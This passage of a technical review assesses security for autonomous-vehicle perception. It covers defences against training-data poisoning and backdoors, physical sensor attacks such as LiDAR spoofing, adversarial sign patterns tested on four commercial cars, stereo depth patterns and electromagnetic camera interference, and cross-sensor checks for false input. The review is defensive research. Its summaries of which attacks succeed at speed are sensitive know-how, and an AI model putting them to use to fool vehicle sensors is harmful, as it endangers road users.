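Meta-Sift stopped most attacks at the low poisoning rate, but the resulting classifier got seven out of eight clean images wrong. The ranking reversed on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, where Meta-Sift kept about 71 per cent accuracy and held three attacks below 1 per cent success, while NAD left the classifier unusable. Trigger reconstruction and similar checks caught some simple backdoors but missed Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor.

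Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, which they say probably made several look worse than they are. A developer would tune the settings, but tuning requires known poison, and a real attacker may use a different kind. When the team repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single good run is weak evidence that a defence works. The experiments also cover only image classification. Some researchers have built defences for detectors, such as *AutoDetect* (2025) for military uses, but the figures in the table may not apply to a carmaker's own detector.

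### When a filter removes a real hazard

An outlier filter has no direct way to tell a genuine pedestrian stepping out at night from a poisoned image of a pedestrian with a trigger, because both are unusual. Suppose a filter flags 60 of the 1,000 drives: 15 of the 20 poisoned ones, eight of the 12 night scenes and 37 ordinary drives. If the developers delete all 60, they remove three quarters of the poisoned drives. The five that remain make up 0.5 per cent of the data. Parsons and Li planted their backdoor by poisoning the same share of frames.

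The four remaining night scenes are the developers' only evidence about that danger. Even if the detector passes all four, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate rises from 22 to 53 per cent. The average score would hardly change. A report on a filter should therefore state how many examples it removed from each safety-critical slice, as well as how much planted poison it caught.

Using the filter to queue drives for human review is safer, since 60 drives are few enough to watch. Reviewers can restore deleted boxes, keep genuine hazards and look for an odd object that keeps turning up. Exempting all night scenes from the filter would be a mistake, because an attacker who learned of the exemption would put the poison there.

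### Voting with a guarantee

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) accept that some poisoned data will get through and limit how much of the system it can affect. They divide the training data into parts that share no examples, train a separate model on each part, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content, so an attacker cannot move other people's examples between parts. Each model trains in a fixed order with a fixed random seed, so the same data always produces the same model.

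Adding or deleting one example then changes one part, and so at most one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the only other answer has n₂, the result is certain to survive

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋ additions or deletions

where t is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it does not, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 50 models and a vote of 35 to 15, changing ten votes produces a tie at 25. The answer survives ten changes if ties favour it, and otherwise nine.

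Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an addition, because the altered version may land in a different part and affect a second model. The guarantee then covers only five altered examples, or four if ties go the other way. The developers can raise this back to ten (or nine) altered examples by assigning each example to a part in a way the attacker cannot influence, such as by a random number they give each drive on arrival.

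The way developers divide the training data among the 50 voting models also matters. If they assigned individual frames at random, one staged scene of 50 frames would reach about 32 models. If they kept each drive together, the scene would reach only one. They could also train one model per supplier, so that a dishonest supplier would control only one vote, however many drives it poisoned. If five suppliers' models all gave the same answer, two dishonest suppliers could not change the majority result.

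The guarantee also covers clean-label poison, since it doesn't depend on what the attacker did to the examples. But it only ensures that the answer would stay the same, and that answer may be wrong. The defense is also slow to run in a vehicle. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained 16 narrower models in a total of 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but running all 16 took about six to eight times as long as running the large one.

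Object detection makes the vote harder to define. A classifier gives one answer per image, but a detector gives a list of boxes, and 50 detectors will give lists of different lengths with boxes in slightly different positions. The voting procedure has to match the boxes that refer to the same pedestrian, and an attacker who controls a few models can place boxes to confuse the matching. One workaround is to reduce each model's output to a yes or no for each patch of road, such as whether it contains a person, and certify the answer for each patch. This locates the person less precisely. A frame also contains many patches, and the attacker needs only one where the vote is close.

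Rare scenes are the bigger problem. If the developers divide the 1,000 drives into 50 parts, each model trains on 20 drives, and at least 38 of the 50 models train on no drives in which a pedestrian steps out at night. If only the other 12 models detect such a person, the vote is 38 to 12 for an empty road. The formula then guarantees that 12 or 13 changes to the data cannot alter this wrong answer.

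Levine and Feizi's results on German traffic signs show what happens when examples run short. The training set has 39,209 images in 43 classes.

| Number of models | Images per class for each model (average) | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of the test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 100 | 9 | 55.9% | 4 |

Doubling the number of models should have allowed a stronger guarantee, but each model became so inaccurate that both overall accuracy and the guarantee collapsed. The developers in the running example have only 12 night step-outs, an average of 0.24 per model. Wang and Feizi found evidence that the number of models a dataset can support is roughly its size divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If a detector needs six night step-outs to learn to find such pedestrians, 12 are enough for only two models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture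 on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can do much better than this limit.

The developers could lower the number of votes required to report a person. If ten votes out of 50 are enough, the system reports the night pedestrian that 12 models detect, and an attacker has to change three of those 12 votes to hide the pedestrian. The lower threshold also produces more false alarms, since any ten models can now cause one.

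Protecting only the labels is much easier. If the developers trust the images, every model can first learn from all of them without labels, and then use the labels from its own part of the data. On the traffic signs, a vote of 400 such models reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, and at least half of the answers survived 176 changed labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of models needed by calculating how many false labels it takes to flip each model's vote. The original guarantee assumes that one is enough. If ten models vote 7 to 3, and each needs at least 40 false labels to change its vote, an attacker needs at least 80 to force a tie, compared with two under the original assumption. On CIFAR-10, ten models with this calculation withstood up to 26.5 per cent more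 false labels, at the median, than 1,000 models with the old one.

With ten parts, most of the models in the running example could each have their own night scene. But the main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks that classify images, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who stages a scene or alters a recording.

### Whether generated data cleans out poison

Generative augmentation trains a model to produce new examples like the old ones. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also cleans a poisoned dataset of 3D point clouds, and found the opposite. Some researchers have suggested that it might clean a dataset because a generator tends to reproduce what most examples have in common, and so might leave out a small amount of poison.

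They trained two classifiers to tell two classes of object apart, with 1,500 training objects in each class. To poison one class, they deleted a random half of the points from up to 40 per cent of its objects and left the labels correct. They trained one classifier directly on this data and the other using objects from a generator trained on the poisoned class. Attack success here means the additional objects of the poisoned class that the classifier missed, as a share of all test objects.

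| Share of the class poisoned | Attack success without the generator | Attack success with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Only half of the 600 test objects belong to the poisoned class. The attack made the classifier miss about a further 12 per cent of that class without the generator and 35 per cent with it. At 40 per cent poisoning, the F1 score was 0.93 without the generator and 0.79 with it, but this gap overstates the effect of the poison. The classifier trained on generated objects already scored about 0.1 lower at low poisoning rates, probably because those objects were worse training material. Attack success is the fairer measure because it compares each classifier with its own result before the attack.

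The experiment is enough to rule out generated data as a dependable cleaning step, but it differs greatly from real driving. It used only two classes of objects from ModelNet, a collection of computer-drawn shapes, and one crude attack without a trigger. It cannot show whether a generator would preserve a backdoor, or what would happen at the 0.5 per cent rate that a careful attacker might use.

Generating synthetic data can also increase the number of poisoned examples. If the developers make 50 variants of every drive before they discover the attack, the 20 poisoned drives become 1,020. The provenance record of each synthetic scene should therefore list the drives it came from and the data used to train its generator, so the developers can remove the variants along with their source.

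## Testing models against false sensor input

A detector trained on clean data can still fail if an attacker alters what its sensors receive. The attack exploits mistakes the model already makes on unusual input, so it does not need a backdoor. Developers can measure the risk by altering the input themselves. This is difficult because an attack that works on recorded images often fails against a complete car, and occasionally the reverse happens.

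### What an attacker can change

LiDAR spoofing works because the sensor cannot easily distinguish its own light from light from another source. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the attacker's signal arrives through the same channel as the real reflections, so the sensor accepts it. The attacker can add points where there is nothing, or overwrite real reflections so that an object's points disappear.

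Stereo cameras can misjudge the distance to an object with a repeating pattern. Two cameras side by side record the same object at slightly different positions, and the difference is larger for nearer objects. Software calculates the distance by matching points between the two images. On a striped object, it may match a stripe with the neighbouring one and get the distance wrong. This can happen without an attacker, for instance with a striped fence, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

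Electromagnetic signals can also interfere with the electronics behind a camera's lens and leave coloured strips across the image. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) study this interference in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* and list earlier experiments in which strong light blinded a camera and a laser changed the apparent colour of a traffic light.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Possible error |
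|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern on a sign or road | The look of a surface | A real sign disappears, or a false object appears |
| LiDAR spoofing | Points in the LiDAR data | A real object disappears, or a false one appears |
| Light aimed at a camera | Brightness or colour in the image | An object disappears, or a traffic light seems to change colour |
| Electromagnetic interference | The signal inside the sensor | Objects disappear, or the model misjudges where it can drive |
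| Repeating pattern in view of stereo cameras | The calculated distance | An object seems nearer or farther than it is |

### Four levels of test

Testers can try an attack at four levels, each closer to a car in traffic:

1. Digital change: they edit a recording and run the model on it. This is cheap enough for thousands of trials but, as with digital triggers, the edit may not be physically possible.
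2. Bench sensor: they expose a real sensor to a printed pattern or a false signal. The sensor's noise and built-in filters now affect the result, but the sensor and the target usually stay still.
3. Test track: they mount the sensor on a moving vehicle and record what the model detects. Distance, angle, vibration and lighting all change during the approach.
4. Complete vehicle: they run the whole system, including the tracker, the planner and the brakes, and record what the car does.

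An attack can fail at several steps. Early experiments put false points into a LiDAR unit's output, but a 2019 study summarised in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) found that the learned detector made spoofing difficult. In a complete vehicle, the software may discard an object that appears in only one or two frames. The attacker may also have designed the attack for a model that differs from the carmaker's.

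Testers still need to test at levels below the complete vehicle. If an attack fails against a complete vehicle, they cannot tell whether the model resisted it or software downstream of the model corrected the error, so they do not know whether the attack would still fail after the next software update.

### Budgets, controls and unfamiliar views

An attack's success rate means little unless it is reported with the attack's budget, the limit on how much of the input the attacker may change. The budget might be the area of a printed pattern, the number of LiDAR points or the duration of a signal. Testers should raise the budget in steps and report the success rate at each step.

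The result also depends on which points the attacker alters. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) divided a LiDAR unit's view into one-degree slices and digitally altered the points in some of them. They had to alter 50 randomly chosen slices to reduce the PointPillars detector's recall on nearby cars to zero, but only 30 when they chose the slices the detector relied on most. A tester who only removes points at random would therefore overestimate the detector's robustness.

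Benign controls show how often the same error occurs without the attack. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) generated patterns that resemble an ordinary road surface but make a camera-based detector report a vehicle. They added the patterns digitally to nuScenes images, making 2,000 attempts per detector. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the pattern's centre. They compared the results with those for the unaltered road, a random pattern and a flat picture of a real vehicle. The table shows three of the six detector versions they tested.

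| Detector | Unaltered road | Random pattern | Picture of a vehicle | Attack pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet4D | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVFormer | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |

On BEVFormer, the attack pattern did far better than any control. On BEVDet4D, a flat picture of a vehicle did almost as well as the attack, so the problem is largely that this detector reports pictures as solid objects. This could cause false alarms even without an attacker. The attack's success rate also depends on how success is defined. On BEVDet, it falls from 62.6 to 23.3 per cent if the reported object has to be within half a metre of the pattern's centre.

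Testers also need to try each pattern on views that the attacker did not use to design it. In the main experiment, the team adapted each pattern to the scene they tested it in. Without that step, the attack's success rate on BEVDet was only 23.4 per cent. A real attacker could photograph a road in advance, but the light and traffic would be different when the target arrived.

The printed pattern succeeded in 49.4 per cent of 344 attempts in sunlight, 28.3 per cent of 276 in shade and 19.5 per cent of 292 indoors. The attempts are probably frames from a few recordings and therefore not independent. The team tested the pattern with their own camera platform and a detector trained for that camera, not with a road vehicle's own perception system.

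Developers who train a defence on known attack patterns need to test it on others. Wang, He and colleagues briefly retrained detectors on images that contained an attack pattern. On BEVDet, this cut the success rate of an older method, which produces a single fixed pattern, from 91 per cent to less than 2 per cent. A newer method, which can generate many different patterns, still succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Developers who tested only the fixed pattern would have thought the problem almost solved. An adaptive attack would be an even harder test.

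### Printed signs and four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four complete, commercially available cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each car came from a different brand among the 15 best-selling in the United States, and they did not reveal which result belonged to which car. All four cars recognise traffic signs by camera and display them to the driver. One recognises only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which gives five combinations of car and sign type.

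The team reproduced three published methods for hiding signs, called RP2, SIB and FTE. They used each method to design patterns against two publicly known detectors, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. In this threat model, the attacker cannot inspect the car's software, so the attack depends on a pattern designed for another model also working on the car's.

Each car passed each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in sunny weather. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. As a control, the cars also passed unaltered signs, and every car displayed them in all three runs.

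| Car | Sign | Patterns that worked |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any of the three runs and two worked in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent. The original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for patterns designed on one academic model and tested on another.

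The published success rates did not predict which methods would work. FTE had the highest, 89.8 per cent, but did not affect any of the four cars. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9 per cent, but one of its patterns hid the stop sign from C2 every time. So a commercial system can be harder to fool than an academic model in general but easier to fool with a particular pattern.

Three runs per combination are very few. By the formula used earlier for scenes without a miss, an attack that fails three times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 63 per cent. Wang, Xie and colleagues explain that three runs took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during a much longer session.

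They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate counts all the cars sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands. It therefore reflects the brands' market share and is weak evidence about their other models.

### How a stored sign changes the score

Wang, Xie and colleagues think the low success rate may be partly due to how cars store detected signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 treated the sign as present every time, and cleared it from memory only after passing its position. C1 did not store signs this way.

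In a car that stores signs, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An attacker who wants the car to display a false sign has to fool it only once. Suppose there are m such moments, the results are independent, and the attack succeeds at each moment with probability f. Then

probability of hiding a real sign = fᵐ

probability of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

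The number of moments is m = d / (v·t), where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to detect and store the sign. If d is 30 metres, v is 15 metres per second and t is 0.1 seconds, there are 20 moments.

If an approach consists of 20 independent moments, a hiding attack that succeeds at 90 per cent of moments succeeds over the whole approach only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), because it must work at every moment. A false sign needs to fool the detector only once, so one that works at 10 per cent of moments succeeds 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A tester who looked only at single-frame results would have dismissed the false sign, which is the more dangerous attack.

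As with backdoors, results for neighbouring frames are unlikely to be independent. If the results at all 20 moments were always the same, the success rates would stay at 90 and 10 per cent. The true rates probably lie between these figures and those calculated by assuming independence.

The team applied a version of these formulas to the three hiding methods and calculated a separate success rate for each 5-metre range of distance. In these tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

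| Method | Lowest success in any 5-metre range | Average success over 30 metres | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 3.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly at distances of more than 20 metres, but this is little use to an attacker if the car detects the sign at 7 metres. SIB was about three times as good at hiding a sign as at creating one when measured frame by frame, but over the whole approach its estimated success rates were 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for creating.

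The estimates in the table are averages over three driving speeds and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The team used a range of storage times because it knew only that one second was long enough for the car to store a sign. The choice of storage time has a large effect. At 30 mph, the formula gives SIB a success rate of about 70 per cent if the car needs a full second, and 0.1 per cent if it needs 0.05 seconds.

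Stored signs cannot fully explain the results on the four cars. C1 resisted all six patterns even though it does not store signs, and both successful attacks were against C2, which does store them. The low test speed may also have made the cars look safer than they are. A car at 5 mph has six times as long to detect a sign as one at 30 mph, so some of the patterns that failed on the roof might work on a road.

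### LiDAR attacks at driving speed

Until recently, researchers had tested physical attacks on LiDAR only against stationary or slow vehicles. *You Can't See Me* (2022) attributes this partly to the difficulty of aiming at a moving sensor and synchronizing with its scan from far away. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) hid a car from a LiDAR-based detector by sending electromagnetic interference from another moving car and from the roadside, but the target vehicle moved at less than 10 km/h.

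Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, attacked a vehicle driving at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. In the earlier spoofing tests they list, no target moved faster than 5 km/h and the longest range was 15 metres. An attack that removes LiDAR points succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away. Braking alone takes about 20 metres at 60 km/h, so by then the vehicle could no longer stop in time.

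Some newer LiDAR units mark their pulses so that they can recognise their own reflections. Manufacturers added this feature to stop LiDAR units from interfering with each other, but it also blocks much of the older removal attack. Sato and colleagues designed and tested an adaptive version of the attack that uses partial knowledge of how the sensor scans. It removed at least 96 per cent of the points in the target area despite the marking. A manufacturer that had tested only the older attack would have overestimated how well the marking protects the sensor.

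The adaptive attack against the moving vehicle succeeded every time until the vehicle was 40 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h with a reaction time of one second needs about 36 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 74 metres on wet asphalt, according to the stopping formula in the NIST study. If the hidden obstacle was next to the attacker and reappeared at 40 metres, the car could barely stop in time on a dry road but would hit the obstacle on a wet one.

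Adding false points also worked at 60 km/h. However, the attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire, and many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses to prevent that.

In their highest-level test, Sato and colleagues used a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect a car-sized object in front of it and crashed into a mock car. According to the project's website, they ran this removal test at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. The result at 60 km/h therefore concerns only what the perception model detected. The attack could plausibly cause a crash at that speed, but no test has shown this.

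The threat model in *You Can't See Me* limits the result to a straight, flat road and a LiDAR unit at a known height. Cars with several LiDAR units may be harder to attack because the method could affect only one at a time, and other sensors might contradict the altered data.

### False depth and disturbed images

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, tested repeating patterns on two standard stereo matching algorithms, three learned models, a system that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop on dry asphalt, so a 20-metre error could use up its entire stopping distance.

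In a physical driving test, a half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The University of Florida describes a test in which researchers projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. The team tested speeds of up to 40 km/h only in the CARLA simulator. The half-second result concerns needless braking, so a separate test is needed for cases where a car drives into an obstacle because it seems farther away than it is.

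Existing defences did not stop the attack. The team's own defence uses similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress false depths. Striped fences can cause the same error, so developers should include such objects in ordinary tests as well as security tests.

The physical evidence for electromagnetic interference with cameras is weaker. Liao, Yan and colleagues simulated the coloured strips on 10,000 road images and ran three models that detect vehicles and mark the drivable part of the road. The table shows the average fall in accuracy compared with images without an attack.

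| Scene and task | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, detecting vehicles | 22% | 53% | 71% |
| City street, detecting vehicles | 10% | 36% | 59% |
| Highway, marking drivable road | 3% | 8% | 14% |
| City street, marking drivable road | 2% | 7% | 13% |

To check the simulation, the team compared it with 300 images from real attacks, made from 100 photographs at three levels of severity. The loss of detection accuracy did not differ significantly between real and simulated images. This is encouraging, but the comparison could have missed a difference, especially with only 100 photographs. The team had also copied the number and position of the strips from the real images, so the comparison supports the way they draw a strip but does not test how many strips an attacker could produce on a moving car.

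The three models detected only vehicles, so the figures do not apply to pedestrians. The losses in marking drivable road were smaller but not necessarily less dangerous. In some attacked images, a model marked the oncoming lane as drivable, and an average over the whole image can hide such an error.

### When accuracy and safety come apart

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) attacked two stereo-camera detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, on 600 recorded KITTI scenes and passed the detected objects to a planner. They measured the safe driving rate, which is how often the planner found a path without a collision. One attack made tiny changes to every pixel, and the other placed a small patch in the image. The table shows results for driving straight ahead.

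| Detector and attack | Average precision before | After | Safe driving rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, weakest change to every pixel | 53.0% | 14.5% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in the driving direction | 38.2% | 35.2% | 95.3% | 54.7% |

DSGN lost almost three quarters of its precision, with no loss of safety by this measure. Stereo R-CNN lost only three points of precision, but its safe driving rate fell by more than 40 points. The results differ because of where the errors occurred. Changing every pixel mostly created false objects at the roadside, which lowered precision but did not block the car, while the patch created a false object in the car's path.

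After the fall to 54.7 per cent, most of the failures were scenes in which the planner found no path, not collisions. This happened in 42.5 per cent of all scenes, and a real car would then probably stop. Where the planner did find a path, the collision rate rose from 1.1 to 4.7 per cent. Stopping for no reason can be dangerous on a fast road, but testers should report it separately from collisions.

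The DSGN result may also understate the danger of the attack. A detection counted towards precision only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70 per cent, so a badly placed box counted as an error even if the planner could still have used it. The planner also had to travel only 15 metres, and many scenes may have had nothing in the way. Anyone repeating the experiment should include a run that gives the planner an empty list of objects. If the safe driving rate stays high, the scenes are too easy to show the effect of missing an object.

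In Sadeghi and colleagues' search for harmful perception errors, the planner crashed while the perception score was close to perfect, which supports the other half of the finding. Developers therefore cannot judge which attacks matter most by how much accuracy the model loses under attack.

The developers of the pedestrian detector in the running example could drive towards a dummy 20 times on a track with the attack active. Suppose the detector misses the dummy in 60 per cent of frames, reports it too late in five of the 20 approaches, and the car hits it once. A report that gave only the collision would omit the five late detections, in most of which another part of the system prevented a crash. The collision rate is also very uncertain, because one collision in 20 independent approaches is compatible with a true rate from 0.1 to 25 per cent.

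## Comparing sensors, frames and vehicles to detect false input

An attacker who fools one sensor usually leaves the others unaffected, so a vehicle can detect some false input by checking whether its sensors disagree. These checks can cause harm if they make the car brake unnecessarily or ignore a real pedestrian. Tests therefore have to measure the checks' false alarms as carefully as the attacks they detect.

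### From prediction to response

A cross-check has four steps:

1. Take what one sensor reports and work out what a second sensor, the next frame or a nearby vehicle should report if it is true.
2. Measure how far the actual report differs from that prediction.
3. Compare the difference with a threshold, which developers set on clean data according to how many false alarms they can accept.
4. Choose a response that is safe whether the object is real or false.

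*Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, 2022) used this approach to compare LiDAR with a pair of cameras. The shift of an object between the two camera images, called the disparity, is d = f·b/z, where f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the cameras and z the distance to the object. Zhang converted the LiDAR distances into disparities and counted a pixel as inconsistent if the LiDAR and camera disparities differed by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5 per cent. The method raised an alarm if the share of inconsistent pixels exceeded the threshold.

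Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when its LiDAR detects a stationary car 40 metres ahead, but its cameras show only a wall 80 metres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car at 40 metres should produce a disparity of 12.5 pixels. The cameras measure 6.25 pixels there, which matches the wall and conflicts with the LiDAR. A tenth of a second later, a stationary object should be 1.4 metres closer. If it is still 40 metres away, it could be a ghost or a real vehicle moving at the same speed. A car in the next lane with a clear view could provide evidence that it is a ghost by reporting that stretch of road as empty.

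The car needs 27 metres to stop on dry asphalt, according to the NIST stopping formula with a one-second reaction time, so it can slow gently and check further frames for about 0.9 seconds before it has to brake hard. On wet asphalt it needs 54 metres, so it has no time to check further frames before braking hard.

Detection also depends on the size of the area compared. At 40 metres, a ghost 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high fills about 0.2 per cent of a KITTI image. A check that requires 1 per cent of the whole image's pixels to be inconsistent could miss it, while a comparison within the object's outline would show nearly every pixel to be inconsistent.

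Zhang's check detected 99.89 per cent of simulated attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Comparing lists of detected objects found only about 65 per cent. But these attacks were large. The false LiDAR objects were 6 to 10 metres away, and even the smallest light spot was as tall as the camera image.

Zhang could also identify a single attacked sensor using one LiDAR and three cameras. One camera serves as the reference, and the method compares the other three sensors in pairs. If the LiDAR is wrong, both comparisons that include it fail and the comparison between the two cameras passes. If the reference camera is wrong, all three comparisons fail. But all three also fail if an attacker fools the LiDAR and one of the other cameras together, and the method would then wrongly identify the reference camera as the attacked sensor.

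### Why most alarms are false

Let p be the share of drives that include an attack, D the share of attacks that the check detects, and F the share of clean drives with a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is due to an attack is

P(attack | alarm) = D·p / (D·p + F·(1 − p))

Suppose one drive in 100,000 includes an attack, the check detects 99 per cent of attacks, and 1 per cent of clean drives trigger a false alarm. A million drives would then produce about ten correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Detecting every attack would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 clean drives.

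The value of p is an assumption, because attackers choose when and where to act. If several vehicles raise an alarm at the same spot, an attack there is more likely, but a reflective shop window could also cause the alarms.

Most contradictions therefore have ordinary causes, so it is dangerous to delete every object that only one sensor detects. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of LiDAR attacks that use mirrors, warns that a camera in low light can miss a real obstacle that LiDAR detects clearly. If only a tenth of the 10,000 false alarms came from such obstacles, deleting the objects would remove 1,000 real obstacles along with the ten ghosts.

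Many studies report false alarms per frame, which makes the alarms look rarer than they are. At ten frames a second, a 1 per cent rate means one false alarm every ten seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every 28 hours if the frames were independent, but glare can last for many frames and cause false alarms in consecutive ones. Waiting for three frames also takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres.

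Unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. With a one-second delay, a full stop from 50 km/h shortens the gap by 13.9 metres, so a driver 10 metres behind would hit the car. Slowing by 10 km/h shortens it by only 2.8 metres. Many more false alarms are therefore acceptable if they trigger gentle slowing rather than emergency braking.

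### Rain, glare and blocked views

A threshold set only in clear weather will cause more false alarms in service. Suppose 1 per cent of dry drives and 10 per cent of rainy ones set off a false alarm, and it rains on a tenth of drives. The overall rate is then 1.9 per cent, and more than half of the false alarms occur on rainy drives. Raising the threshold in rain would reduce them, but it would also miss more attacks, so an attacker could wait for rain. Testers need drives with and without attacks in each weather condition, and should report the rates of false alarms and missed attacks for each.

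Blocked views cause contradictions even when every sensor works properly. A roof-mounted LiDAR may detect a pedestrian over a parked car that blocks a lower camera's view. The prediction therefore needs a third answer, "cannot see", alongside "object" and "empty". The pedestrian's absence from the camera image is evidence against the LiDAR detection only if the camera had a clear view of the spot.

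The 12 night scenes in the running example belong in this test, because one sensor is likely to detect a person stepping out from behind a vehicle before another sensor does. Even if none of the 12 sets off a false alarm, the true rate in such scenes could be as high as 22 per cent.

### Why fusion is not a cross-check

A fused model combines data from several sensors into one list of objects. That list does not necessarily show that the sensors disagreed, and the model may have learned to rely almost entirely on one sensor. Developers therefore need separate results from each sensor to run a cross-check.

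*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* measured this reliance with DejaVu, an attack that delays data from one or both sensors. The delayed readings are genuine but out of date. The table shows the effect of a one-frame delay on two detectors and a tracker. The detector scores are mAP, and the tracker's score is MOTA, which falls when the tracker misses objects, reports false ones or confuses one with another.

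| Model and object | No delay | Camera late | LiDAR late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 87.6 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 85.0 | 57.2 | 25.6 |
| MMF-JDT tracker, cars | 82.1 | 72.4 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

MVXNet hardly used the camera to locate objects, and even a five-frame delay in the images made almost no difference. The tracker relied more on the camera, and its score fell to 22.1 when the images were three frames late. Adding a second sensor therefore doesn't guarantee a backup.

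The drop from 84.1 to 9.7 does not mean that MVXNet failed to detect nine cars in ten, because a box drawn around a car's previous position can count as a miss. If a 4-metre car has moved one metre along its length, the IoU between its old and new boxes is 0.6, below KITTI's usual threshold of 0.7. Oddly, BEVFusion's score for cars stays at 30.5 whether the LiDAR is one frame late or five, although traffic would have moved much further in five frames.

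The tracker still scored 80.9 when both sensors were five frames late. Five frames in KITTI last about half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. The data from the two sensors still matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the delay. To detect it, the vehicle would need an independent clock or a comparison with its own measured motion.

In simulation, the DejaVu attack made the driving system Autoware miss an oncoming truck and crash, and brake for a vehicle that had already passed. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, and the team did not test the attack on a physical vehicle. They propose signed timestamps, checks for stale data and slower driving when confidence is low as defences, but did not test them.

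The survey *SoK* describes how an object missing from the LiDAR data can cause a collision when sensor fusion relies mainly on LiDAR. A careful attacker might also fool the camera and LiDAR at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes creating a ghost object that appears in the data from both sensors at the same place and time. This would be harder than fooling one sensor, but it means that agreement between sensors does not prove an object exists.

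### A detector for altered camera images

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to look for contradictions between three overlapping camera views and between successive frames. It labels the current images as clean or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, ghost objects added digitally, or coloured strips from electromagnetic interference. They trained it on one route in the CARLA simulator and tested it on another.

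AD² classified all 4,450 test examples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per example on a graphics processor. An existing detector, CyberDet, reached 98.1 per cent accuracy and took 0.26 milliseconds. The test attacks were of the same three types as those in the training data, so the network might have learned to recognise how each type looks without comparing the views. In the same study, a method that looked only for departures from clean images partly separated the blurred images but not the other two kinds.

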